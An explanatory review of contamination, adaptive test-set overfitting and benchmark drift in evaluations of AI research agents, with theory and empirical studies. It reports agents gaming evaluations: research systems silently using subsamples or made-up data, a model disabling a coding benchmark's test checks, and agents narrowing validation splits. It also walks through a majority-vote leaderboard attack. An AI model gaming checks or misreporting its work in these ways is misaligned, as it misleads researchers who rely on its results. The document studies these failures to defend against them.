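# Data contamination and benchmark drift in evaluations of automatically generated research

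## Automated research, benchmarks, contamination and drift

Automated research is scientific work in which an AI system decides what to try next. The system is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, with tools for writing code, running it and searching the web. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and defines a research agent as one that carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage. Some agents only propose hypotheses, while others take an idea to a finished manuscript. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) points out that most of the autonomous ones do research on machine learning itself. The field suits them because its experiments are programs with numerical results.

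That number usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, methods and now research agents. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, includes in its definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as its shared framework for comparison.

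Most scores in machine learning depend on dividing the data into three parts. Researchers fit models on training data, choose between them using validation data, and use test data to estimate how well the chosen model will do on cases it has not seen. The estimate is valid only if nothing about the test data has influenced the model or the choice. A careful evaluator may also keep a holdout, a set that neither the agent nor its selection process touches, and use it only to check the result afterwards.

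### The research loop

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a minimal version of the automated research loop. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent edits a training script, runs a short experiment (five minutes, for example), reads the validation score, and keeps the edit if the score improved. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries something else. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same cycle and requires a stated hypothesis for each trial.

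Suppose an agent is asked to improve a text classifier that sorts customer complaints by topic. It first proposes a change, such as a different way of splitting words into pieces. The proposal draws on the training data of the agent's language model and on anything the agent looks up. Information about the test set can already enter at this stage, because the test complaints may have been on the web for years. The agent then edits the code. This can change the evaluation, because the script that trains the classifier often also loads the data and computes the score. For example, an edit that drops the hardest topic from the validation set raises accuracy without improving the classifier.

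During training, test complaints can end up in the training set through duplicates or because the agent merges two files. The agent may also work on a subsample or on data it has made up. Luo and colleagues saw two open-source research systems occasionally do this and leave it out of the papers they generated.

Each time the agent uses a score to choose its next experiment, a little information about the scored data enters the search. After several hundred rounds, the surviving edits partly reflect quirks of that data. This is the normal use of validation data, and it does no harm to the final estimate if a separate test set is still untouched. If the score comes from the test set, however, information about that set enters the search every round. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes an automated loop for building specialised models, uses the same evaluation set to find errors, select the model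 and decide when to stop. It warns that the winning model may overfit that set, and recommends a separate test set for the final report.

The last steps are selecting a result and writing it up. If whoever selects the result can see the test scores, they will tend to favour runs that happened to do well on the test set, which is called post-hoc selection. Luo and colleagues found that the selection mechanism in both of their systems had access to test results. The write-up adds no test information, but it can change what appears to have been measured, for example if the agent scored its classifier on a third of the complaints and the paper reports the figure as accuracy on all of them.

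### Judging the agent and judging its finding

A score at the end of this loop can support the claim that the agent is good at research, or the separate claim that its finding is true, in this case that the new way of cutting words makes complaint classifiers more accurate. Ding and colleagues build their survey around a similar distinction, between whether an agent can finish a research task and whether anyone can verify its claims.

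Whether a finding is correct and whether the agent showed research ability are separate questions. If the agent remembered a winning solution from its training data, its classifier may be as good as reported, but the score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a problem nobody has solved. If an agent with no prior knowledge of the data tries 600 sensible variants and reports the one with the best test score, it has shown some skill at search, but its reported accuracy is probably too high.

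Whether prior knowledge undermines a score depends on what the study claims. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their agents mostly combined and transferred known techniques. This isn't a problem for their claim that the agents improved some public training recipes, but it would be a serious one if they claimed that the agents had invented new methods.

### Five routes of contamination

Contamination occurs when a system gets information about the answers by a route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts these routes into five types, based on whether the information arrives through training or during the evaluation run and, if through training, what it is about. The examples below are illustrations from research tasks.

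| Type | What the information concerns | Example | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | An agent must classify scientific abstracts, and the language model's training data contains those abstracts with their labels. | Keeping the items private |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | A private test asks which gene causes a patient's disease, and the training data contains the published case report behind the question. | Tracing sources; writing items that no single source answers |
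| Temporal | The later resolution of the question | An agent must predict the outcome of a drug trial, and the training data already includes the result. | Using questions still open at the model's knowledge cutoff, the date where its training data ends |
| Distributional | The general pattern of such items | A new data-analysis task follows so common a template that a stock solution works without the reasoning the task should require. | Varying or regenerating the items while testing the same ability |
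| Acquired | The answer, found during the run | An agent with the task of reproducing a paper's result finds the authors' output file and copies the figure. | Isolating the run, cleaning its environment and reading the log |

The types are ordered so that the usual remedy for each one does not prevent the next. A private test set, probably the best-known safeguard, therefore prevents only direct contamination, since even an unpublished benchmark can be based on published case reports. Angulo and colleagues distinguish direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrase or translation of a test item counts as direct because privacy would have prevented exposure to it.

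The first four kinds of contamination depend on the relation between a benchmark and a body of training data, and one can in principle assess them when the benchmark comes out. Acquired contamination, the fifth kind, depends on the particular model, run and permissions, so the benchmark's makers cannot rule it out for other people's evaluations. The taxonomy's disclosure form therefore accompanies a score rather than a benchmark.

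This scheme comes from a single preprint, and four of its five types had names in earlier work. The preprint does not yet test the scheme on a broad set of documented contamination cases, and it acknowledges that some boundaries are unclear, particularly between distributional contamination and the older complaint that a test does not measure what it is supposed to. The scheme is useful mainly because it links each route of contamination to a remedy.

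### Benchmark drift

Benchmark drift here means a change in what a benchmark's score measures while the benchmark keeps its name. The term has no settled meaning, and papers often use it, or similar terms, for other things. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) uses it for both saturation, where the best models reach the top of the scale, and the practice of optimising models for public tests. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses "drift" for a model's answer changing between right and wrong when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. *The Moving Target* (2026) keeps the benchmarks fixed and uses the word for score changes between successive releases of a model. In the last two papers, the model's answers vary while the test still measures the same thing.

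One of the two forms of drift in the narrower sense occurs within a run, when the agent itself changes the data subset, the metric or the scoring code. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), about an automated research loop for four-legged robots, notes that loops with a single score are known to raise it by narrowing the validation split or changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Narrowing the split is plainly drift, but trying seeds until one gives a high score is closer to selection, because the measure stays the same. The paper's countermeasure is a card for each experiment that records the prediction and the outcome in a fixed format and can't be altered later.

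Maintainers change a benchmark's tasks, grader or harness (the software around the model: prompts, tools, time limits and scoring code) between versions, often for good reason. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. The audit found 28 defects in the tasks, 12 of which had appeared only after release, as the outside software that the tasks rely on changed. A benchmark can therefore drift even when its maintainers change nothing. After the repairs, some agents' scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking of the 19 agents stayed nearly the same.

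*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) concludes that people's evaluations of scientific ideas change over time. In the study, tuning an idea-generating system to human judgments from a single point in time produced gains, but these disappeared once the analysis accounted for that change.

### Four faults in one example

Say the complaint classifier starts at 84% accuracy and the agent reports 90%. Several quite different things could be wrong with the second figure.

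Contamination is possible here because the language model's training data may have included the labelled test complaints, and the agent may have written rules that happen to fit them.

An agent can also overfit a test set without ever seeing a label. For example, it might submit 600 variants, read the test score after each, and base every new attempt on the ones that had raised the score. This is adaptive overfitting, which means fitting the peculiarities of a reused data set because each attempt depends on earlier scores from it. The problem was known before research agents existed. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Liao and co-authors that lists overfitting from test-set reuse among the common failures of benchmarks. Adaptive overfitting is better named separately from acquired contamination because it needs a different remedy, although it arguably fits that category, since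 each score gives the agent information about the answers during the run. Isolating the run and reading its log would not help here, because the evaluator provides the scores on purpose.

In a third version of the story, either the agent merged two topics that the classifier kept confusing, or the maintainers deleted 200 mislabelled complaints after someone had measured the 84%. This is drift because the two figures measure different things, even though no answers leaked and nobody overfitted.

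Finally, the agent may have found that the scoring script counts an empty answer as correct, and made the classifier return nothing for difficult complaints. This is grader gaming, which means raising a score by acting on the scoring process without doing the task or obtaining its answer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman describe a real case in which a model disabled the checks inside a coding benchmark's test so that its code would pass. They treat grader gaming and "solution contamination" (roughly the acquired type above) as two kinds of evaluation cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its makers implemented it. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the agent's action changes the agent's information about the answer or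 how the scorer treats an answer that is already fixed.

The categories partly overlap. An agent that rewrites the scoring code has gamed the grader and has also caused drift within its run. If someone collected fresh complaints, labelled them with the original topics and scored the classifier with a corrected script, the 90% would probably fall whether the cause was contamination, overfitting, merged topics or grader gaming. A drop in the retest would therefore show that something was wrong, but identifying the cause requires the run record, which logs the agent's actions, code and intermediate results.

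### Why automation matters

People have always been able to make these mistakes by hand. Automation's first effect is to increase the number of attempts. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up the training of a small language model. He then applied them to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster, some evidence that the gains were not specific to the small one. Ning and colleagues measured 2.26 trials an hour for a single agent and 18.15 for a team of ten specialised agents, or roughly 54 and 436 a day.

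The more changes agents try on the same data, the more likely it is that one will score best by chance. In the three main runs of Ning and colleagues, the agents made 1,197 trials and kept 45 changes, and the reported improvements are in the same scores that guided the search. On one task, 900 trials produced an improvement of 0.81%. This is not evidence of overfitting, and the gain may well be real, but testing on fresh data would measure how much of it carries over.

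Supervision also changed. During those runs, no person chose a proposal, edited the code, overrode a score or repaired a failed trial. Someone who runs five experiments a day is likely to notice that the validation set has shrunk, but at 400 a day they may see little besides the best score. The team kept the scoring outside the code that the agents could edit, which guards against fabricated scores but not against overfitting to genuine ones. It also logged every trial, which gives later readers more evidence than most human laboratories leave.

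Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large companies have used for years. He answered that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. Those abilities can also make its scores less trustworthy. A conventional AutoML program chooses from a limited set of options, so it can overfit a validation set but cannot look up the answers or rewrite the metric. An agent with unrestricted use of code and the web can do both unless someone prevents it.

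## What theory says about reusing the same test data

When many attempts are scored on the same test data, luck can inflate the best score. The size of the possible error depends mostly on whether earlier scores influenced later attempts. It stays small even in very large searches if they didn't, but can be several times larger if they did.

### Models fixed in advance

A classifier's true error is the share it gets wrong of all the cases it is meant for, such as all the complaints a company might receive. Its measured error is the share it gets wrong of n test examples, sampled at random from those cases. For a single classifier, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, implies that the probability of the two differing by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

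Now take k classifiers. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε can't exceed the k separate chances added together, so it is at most 2k·exp(−2nε²). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the result equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k measured errors lies within

√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the true error, where ln is the natural logarithm.

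With 1,000 test examples and δ at 5%, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for one classifier, 6.4 for 100 and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on k only through a logarithm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a sharper version of the calculation for ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark on which researchers usually test with 50,000 images. With that many images, 257,397 models, each about 76% accurate, can be scored with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. So an agent that wrote down all its variants before seeing any scores could test a very large number of them with little loss of precision.

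### Why the count fails when scores guide the search

The guarantee holds only if every classifier is independent of the test examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that this fails as early as the second model if its designer has seen the first model's score. An example shows how quickly the information from such scores adds up.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items and a coin toss decided each correct answer, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. An agent submits 100 classifiers that guess at random. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best one scores about 54%. That 4-point error is well within the 6.4 points that the union bound allows.

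The agent then keeps each classifier that scored 50% or more and swaps the yes and no answers of the rest. Every classifier now scores at least 50% on these 1,000 items, and the average is about 51.3%. The agent takes a majority vote of all 100 classifiers on each item. The small advantages add up while the random errors partly cancel, so the vote scores about 60%. With 500 classifiers, it scores about 71%. In both cases, the vote's accuracy on new items is still 50%.

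The attack is adapted from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). Blum and Hardt drop the classifiers that score below chance, while this version inverts them. Dropping them wastes some information, so the vote would reach about 57% with 100 classifiers and 65% with 500. Blum and Hardt prove that the excess grows in proportion to √(k/n).

The agent scored only 101 classifiers in the first case, including the vote. The formula would allow an error of 6.4 points for that number, but the actual error is 10. The union bound has to cover every classifier that the procedure could have produced, not only the ones it scored. The vote depends on 100 decisions to keep or invert, all determined by the test data, so 2¹⁰⁰ different votes were possible. With 2¹⁰⁰ in place of 101, the margin becomes 19 points, which covers the error. This also explains the faster growth, because k decisions allow 2ᵏ votes,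 and the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k.

Sensible researchers don't submit random guesses, but some of their usual methods resemble this attack. Mania and colleagues compare it to selectively combining models into an ensemble. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an ordinary two-step analysis on pure noise. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and every example had 10,000 random variables and a random yes/no label. The simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst used the holdout both to confirm the variables and to score the classifier. An agent that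 tests ideas one at a time and then merges the ones that worked could easily make the same mistake without intending to cheat.

### Limiting what each score reveals

The simplest remedy is to use new test data for every round. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into validation data after it has been used. Collecting enough test sets for an agent that runs hundreds of rounds is expensive, so theorists have looked for ways to reuse the same data while revealing less about it.

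Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout data. In its main version, Thresholdout, the analyst submits a model and the algorithm computes its average score on both the training data and the holdout. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst could have computed that score anyway, so they learn only that the model hasn't noticeably overfitted. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

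The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any single record, so here the analyst learns little about any single holdout example and has little to fit. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In their simulation, Thresholdout removed the false 63%, and when 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The proof doesn't strictly cover these runs, because they used smaller thresholds than it requires.

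In this form, Thresholdout probably works poorly for modern neural networks, because they often fit their training data almost perfectly. Nearly every query would then show a large gap and use up budget. But the proof holds for any source of the first estimate, so an evaluator could use a separate validation set instead of the training data.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, is simpler but has a weaker guarantee. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a set margin, the Ladder rounds the new score, shows it to the participant and stores it as the new best. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again.

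Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models on a test set of n examples. The Ladder avoids this limit because it guarantees only that the best score on the leaderboard is accurate. After k submissions, its error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which depends on k only through its logarithm, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of k. The Ladder's error grows slowly because the best score changes only when a submission beats it by a set margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the best error rate can fall only about 100 times, so there are relatively few sequences of feedback that a participant could have seen.

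Blum and Hardt ran a majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels. It badly biased a leaderboard that reported exact scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-rating competition, the Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as the official one. Both experiments used a variant of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a significance test. Blum and Hardt call that test mainly heuristic because it assumes independence, which does not hold when submissions are chosen based on earlier scores.

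A participant with many accounts can weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of agents would presumably create the same problem if each agent had its own Ladder and they shared what they learned.

### Counting the possible histories

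Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) adapted the Ladder to research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their version answers each submission with one bit, which indicates whether the model beat the best so far. Before the run, the evaluator sets a maximum number of submissions and a maximum number of improvements instead of a margin. The run ends when the agent reaches either limit.

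The guarantee for this procedure rests on a description-length theorem, which Bertran and colleagues take from earlier work by Dwork and co-authors. Suppose the validation data can influence the final model only through a message from a finite set M. Suppose also that the set, and the procedure that turns a message into a model, were settled without reference to the validation data. Then, for errors measured between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every model that any message could produce has a measured error within

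√( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true error, where |M| is the number of possible messages. This is the union bound again, with messages in the place of models. In the coin-toss example the message was 100 bits long, one for each decision to keep or invert.

For the one-bit Ladder, the message is the record of which submissions were improvements. The first submission always counts as one because there is no earlier submission to beat. The positions of the other six improvements among the remaining submissions are therefore enough to identify the leading model after the seventh improvement. With a budget of 50 submissions, those six can be placed in "49 choose 6" ways, or about 14 million.

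Bertran and colleagues work this out for 5,000 validation examples, at most seven improvements and a total failure probability of 5%, split equally between the seven. The margin is about 2.4 points at the first improvement, where only one history is possible, and about 4.7 points at the seventh. The same formulas give margins for two other ways of scoring 50 models on the same data:

| What the agent learns during the search | Possible models to cover | Guaranteed margin |
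|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 models are final | 50 | 2.8 points |
| One bit per model, at most 7 improvements | About 14 million at the seventh improvement | 4.7 points |
| The exact score of every model | About 10¹⁸¹ | 21 points |

The last row uses a count from Mania and colleagues. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so there are (n + 1)⁴⁹ possible sequences of 49 scores, and each could lead the agent to a different next model. The 21 points are an upper bound based on this count, and the actual error may be far smaller. Still, an agent that mainly needs to know whether a change helped loses very little by receiving one bit instead of a full score, and it gets the better guarantee. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents did about as well with one bit as with full scores.

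The margin can be narrower when accuracy is high, because scores then vary less. For a classifier with about 94% measured accuracy, a sharper inequality narrows the interval at the seventh improvement to between 2.5 points below the measured value and 2.0 points above it.

Evaluators can lose the guarantee by setting the budgets after seeing the run. If someone sees seven improvements in a finished run and then declares that seven was the limit, the count of possible histories no longer covers everything that could have happened. Evaluators can still choose the best of several runs afterwards with only a small increase in the margin, as long as the runs were separate. Picking the best of ten multiplies the number of histories by ten, which raises the margin from 4.7 to 4.9 points. That calculation fails if the agents read each other's results during the runs.

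### Why ordinary research may overfit less

Researchers have tuned models against exact scores on the same benchmarks for years. Yet studies with new ImageNet test sets and with Kaggle competitions found much less adaptive overfitting than the worst case allows. Hardly anyone uses the protective algorithms, so they can't explain the difference. Several other explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

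Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary analysts may behave like the Ladder without knowing it. If they use the holdout only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old best, they learn little else from it. The keep-or-undo loop of Karpathy's autoresearch looks similar, but the agent usually sees the score too, and nothing stops it from reading meaning into small differences between failed attempts.

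Another explanation is that the models are alike. If 100 models were copies of one classifier, the union bound would allow for 100 chances of a lucky score when there was only one. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracy but independent errors would do so on 62%. Because of this similarity, researchers can test about four times as many models with the same one-point margin of error.

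That figure applies to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove an adaptive version, but it requires similarity among all the models the search might have produced, including those it never reached. As partial evidence, they compared 20 random designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. The designs agreed on 97.5% of items, though their high accuracy alone would produce about 94% agreement. Mania and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds outside image classification. I expect it to hold for an agent that makes small edits to one script, and less so for a team of agents told to try very different approaches.

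The number of possible answers also affects how easily reusing a test set leads to overfitting. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove that with m classes, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least about m times as many queries to gain a given advantage, as long as the number of queries is small relative to the test set. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible in this setting.

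A real attacker knows more, as when Feldman and colleagues attacked the 1,000-class ImageNet test using a standard model that was already about 75% accurate. They considered only the model's top few guesses for each image, and with two guesses the problem is effectively yes/no again. Their best attack still gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries on 50,000 images. The coin-toss example gained 10 points with the same ratio of queries to items, but the comparison is rough because the ImageNet model already classified most of the images correctly. This protection is weak for benchmarks with few possible answers, such as those where a judge picks the better of two responses.

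The explanation most closely tied to the theorem is that successful methods have short descriptions. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine a referee who knew everything about the field up to the day the test set was created and has slept since. A model's description length is the fewest bits that would let this referee reproduce its result. Because the referee knows nothing about the test set, the union bound can use the number of possible descriptions.

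The referee would understand "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is older than ImageNet, but would need a full explanation of "use batch normalization", which came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on tests like this one. Arora and Zhang described ResNet-152, a large image classifier, in 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the referee already knew an influential earlier model. Its measured error was 4.5%, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The description lengths gave upper limits on its true error of between 7.4% and 9.5%. These limits are loose, but a count based on the network's parameters would have given no useful limit.

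Bertran and colleagues apply the same idea to agents by having one agent describe its method to another in a short prompt. The formal bound is weak here, at about 20 points for a 32-token prompt, 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units in which language models read text). It also covers only the second agent's model. A successful reproduction is therefore evidence that the first agent's method was simple, but it does not guarantee that method's score.

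Mania and colleagues and Arora and Zhang both discuss Zrnic and Hardt's hypothesis that analysts make little use of results from the distant past. Arora and Zhang consider it untestable for the research community as a whole. Developers could test it on agents, because they can control what stays in an agent's memory, but the hypothesis wouldn't fit an agent that rereads a complete log of its trials.

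### When the model has already seen the data

All of these guarantees assume that the agent learns about the validation data only through the feedback covered by the theorem. They do not apply if the agent is a language model that memorised the data during training.

Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 yes/no items whose answers were set by coin toss, the answers have been on the web for years, and the agent's language model has memorized them. The agent writes them into its first submission and scores 100%. Under the one-bit Ladder this is the first improvement, so the margin is 2.4 points and the classifier's accuracy on new items should be at least 97.6%, but it is actually 50%. The formula fails because the procedure that turns feedback into a model already contained the answers. Stricter limits on feedback wouldn't help, because the agent scored 100% before receiving any.

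An agent can open the same kind of channel during a run by finding the validation file, so Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace in their main experiments rather than relying on instructions alone.

Contamination can also be less direct than memorised labels. Arora and Zhang require a referee who has learned nothing since the test set was created. A current language model is far from meeting this requirement, because it has read years of papers about which methods do well on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A prompt that names a standard recipe is short partly because earlier researchers used many queries to find that recipe. An accurate count would have to include what those researchers learned from the test set, which nobody knows how to measure. The practical harm is probably smaller than with memorised answers, because a good training recipe usually works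 on new data too.

Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give reasons to think it doesn't explain their results. Their agents improved over many rounds, whereas agents that had memorized the answers could have started with their best model. The second agent also did worse when the prompt was very short. Pretrained models were banned on tasks such as ImageNet, where the pretraining data might overlap with the validation set. These points make wholesale recall of the answers unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against partial recall.

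They also point to the small gaps between validation and holdout scores. I find this less convincing, because for most of their tasks they made the two sets by randomly splitting one public evaluation set. A language model that had memorised some of that set would do better on both parts, and the gap would stay small. Bertran and colleagues suggest data collected after the model's training cutoff as a more direct test.

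## Comparisons of old tests with newly made ones

Scoring the same systems on a long-used test and on a new one built to be equivalent is a more direct check for inflated scores than any theoretical bound. If the old scores are inflated, the systems should do worse on the new test, but they will also do worse if the new test is slightly harder.

### Three parts of a score difference

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference into three parts. Let S be the old test and D the whole population of cases it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test and its population. In terms of accuracy:

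acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, or how much better a model does on the old test items than on other cases of the same kind. The second is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new population is harder. The third is the sampling gap, the difference due to chance in picking the new items.

Suppose the complaint classifier scores 90% on the old test and 82% on a new one. Its accuracy might be 86% on all complaints like the old ones and 83% on all complaints like the new ones. Of the 8-point fall, 4 points would come from adaptivity (90 to 86), 3 from difficulty (86 to 83) and 1 from sampling error (83 to 82). An evaluator sees only the two test scores. The sampling error is the only part that is easy to limit, because it shrinks as the new test grows. With 10,000 new examples, it is very unlikely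 to exceed about one point.

Recht and colleagues were thinking of researchers who tune models on the test set, but direct contamination also belongs in the first bracket. A model that has memorised the test labels does better on S than on D, and the formula can't distinguish this from adaptive overfitting. Other kinds of contamination may not appear at all. If a model has learned the documents behind both the old and new items, or a template that both tests share, both scores are too high and the inflation cancels out.

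### New photographs for old image benchmarks

The first large comparisons date from 2019, before language models dominated the field. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and two of the researchers labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs that Flickr users had uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid crowdworkers to check them much as the ImageNet team had done.

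Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Later models gained more on the new tests than on the old ones. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test with about 1.1. This did not look like adaptive overfitting, because if years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new tests. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

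Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are probably a little harder for the models. To see how much the choice of images matters, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how often crowdworkers had agreed that an image showed its class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the images with the highest agreement, 3 points lower on images above a 70% threshold, and 12 points lower on a version that matched the original's agreement rates. All the labels were correct, but average accuracy differed by up to 14 points between versions, more than the spread among nearly all the neural networks in the study.

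The version with the 12-point fall matched the original on the only measure of difficulty that Recht and colleagues had, so the case for harder images rests largely on the slope. But a slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Strong models make few errors on the old test, so a harder test spreads them apart even if nobody has overfitted, and this effect could mask a small adaptivity gap that grew over the years. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning may have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. They say that ruling this out would probably require new items from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

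### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, nearly provides such items. It shuffles each competition's test examples and divides them into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. During the competition they see only their public score, and the private score decides the final ranking. If the division is random, the distribution gap is zero, so a large difference between the two scores points to adaptive overfitting.

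In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within 2 percentage points and about as often negative as positive. The five with larger gaps each had either a very small test set or a non-random split between public and private test data. In one of them, about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people.

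Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth of submissions in the four most popular accuracy competitions, because the best submissions should have overfitted the most. Public and private scores matched closely in two competitions, but the public scores were about a point too high in the third and about a point too low in the fourth. A statistical test showed more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so a little overfitting probably happened. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum size for a test set.

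The most heavily used competition had 35,247 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues report 249,344 examples in its public test set in the main text, but only 696 in the appendix. The discrepancy affects how reassuring the case is, because the lack of overfitting would be far more surprising with 696 examples.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of Kaggle data, warns that contestants can easily overfit public leaderboards. Its plots include the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private leaderboard scores, so they are good evidence that overfitting happens but not that it is common.

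Changes in rank are a less reliable sign than changes in score. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, every participant also ran 45 private queries. The system that led on the 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average on the private ones, depending on the metric. But with only 45 queries, chance alone can reorder systems of similar quality.

### New arithmetic problems for language models

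In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k to find out how much contamination inflates language models' scores. GSM1k contains 1,205 new word problems modelled on GSM8k, a public benchmark from 2021. People wrote all of the new problems without help from a language model. The team matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and discarded any problem for which a second person reached a different answer.

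The new problems in GSM1k seem to be about as hard as the old ones in GSM8k. Annotators who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets, but this check is probably weak, because models that old can solve few such problems.

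Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison between April and July 2024, so the models are now old. The largest drops from GSM8k to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. Harder problems probably don't explain the drops, since neither people nor the best models found GSM1k harder. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to lose more points, which suggests partial memorisation. Even so, Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems.

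The leading models lost nothing, perhaps because their developers removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or perhaps because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that one.

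If they are right, equal scores on old and new tests don't show that the training data was clean. Memorisation raises a score only on items that the model would otherwise get wrong, so a strong model could have memorised every answer in GSM8k and still score the same on a new test. Its GSM8k score would still be a roughly accurate measure of its school arithmetic. We can be less sure of this accuracy for research benchmarks, because their tasks are hard enough that recall could make a large difference.

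GSM1k can serve as an unseen test only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, and models trained on later web data may have seen it.

### MLE-bench: new splits of old data

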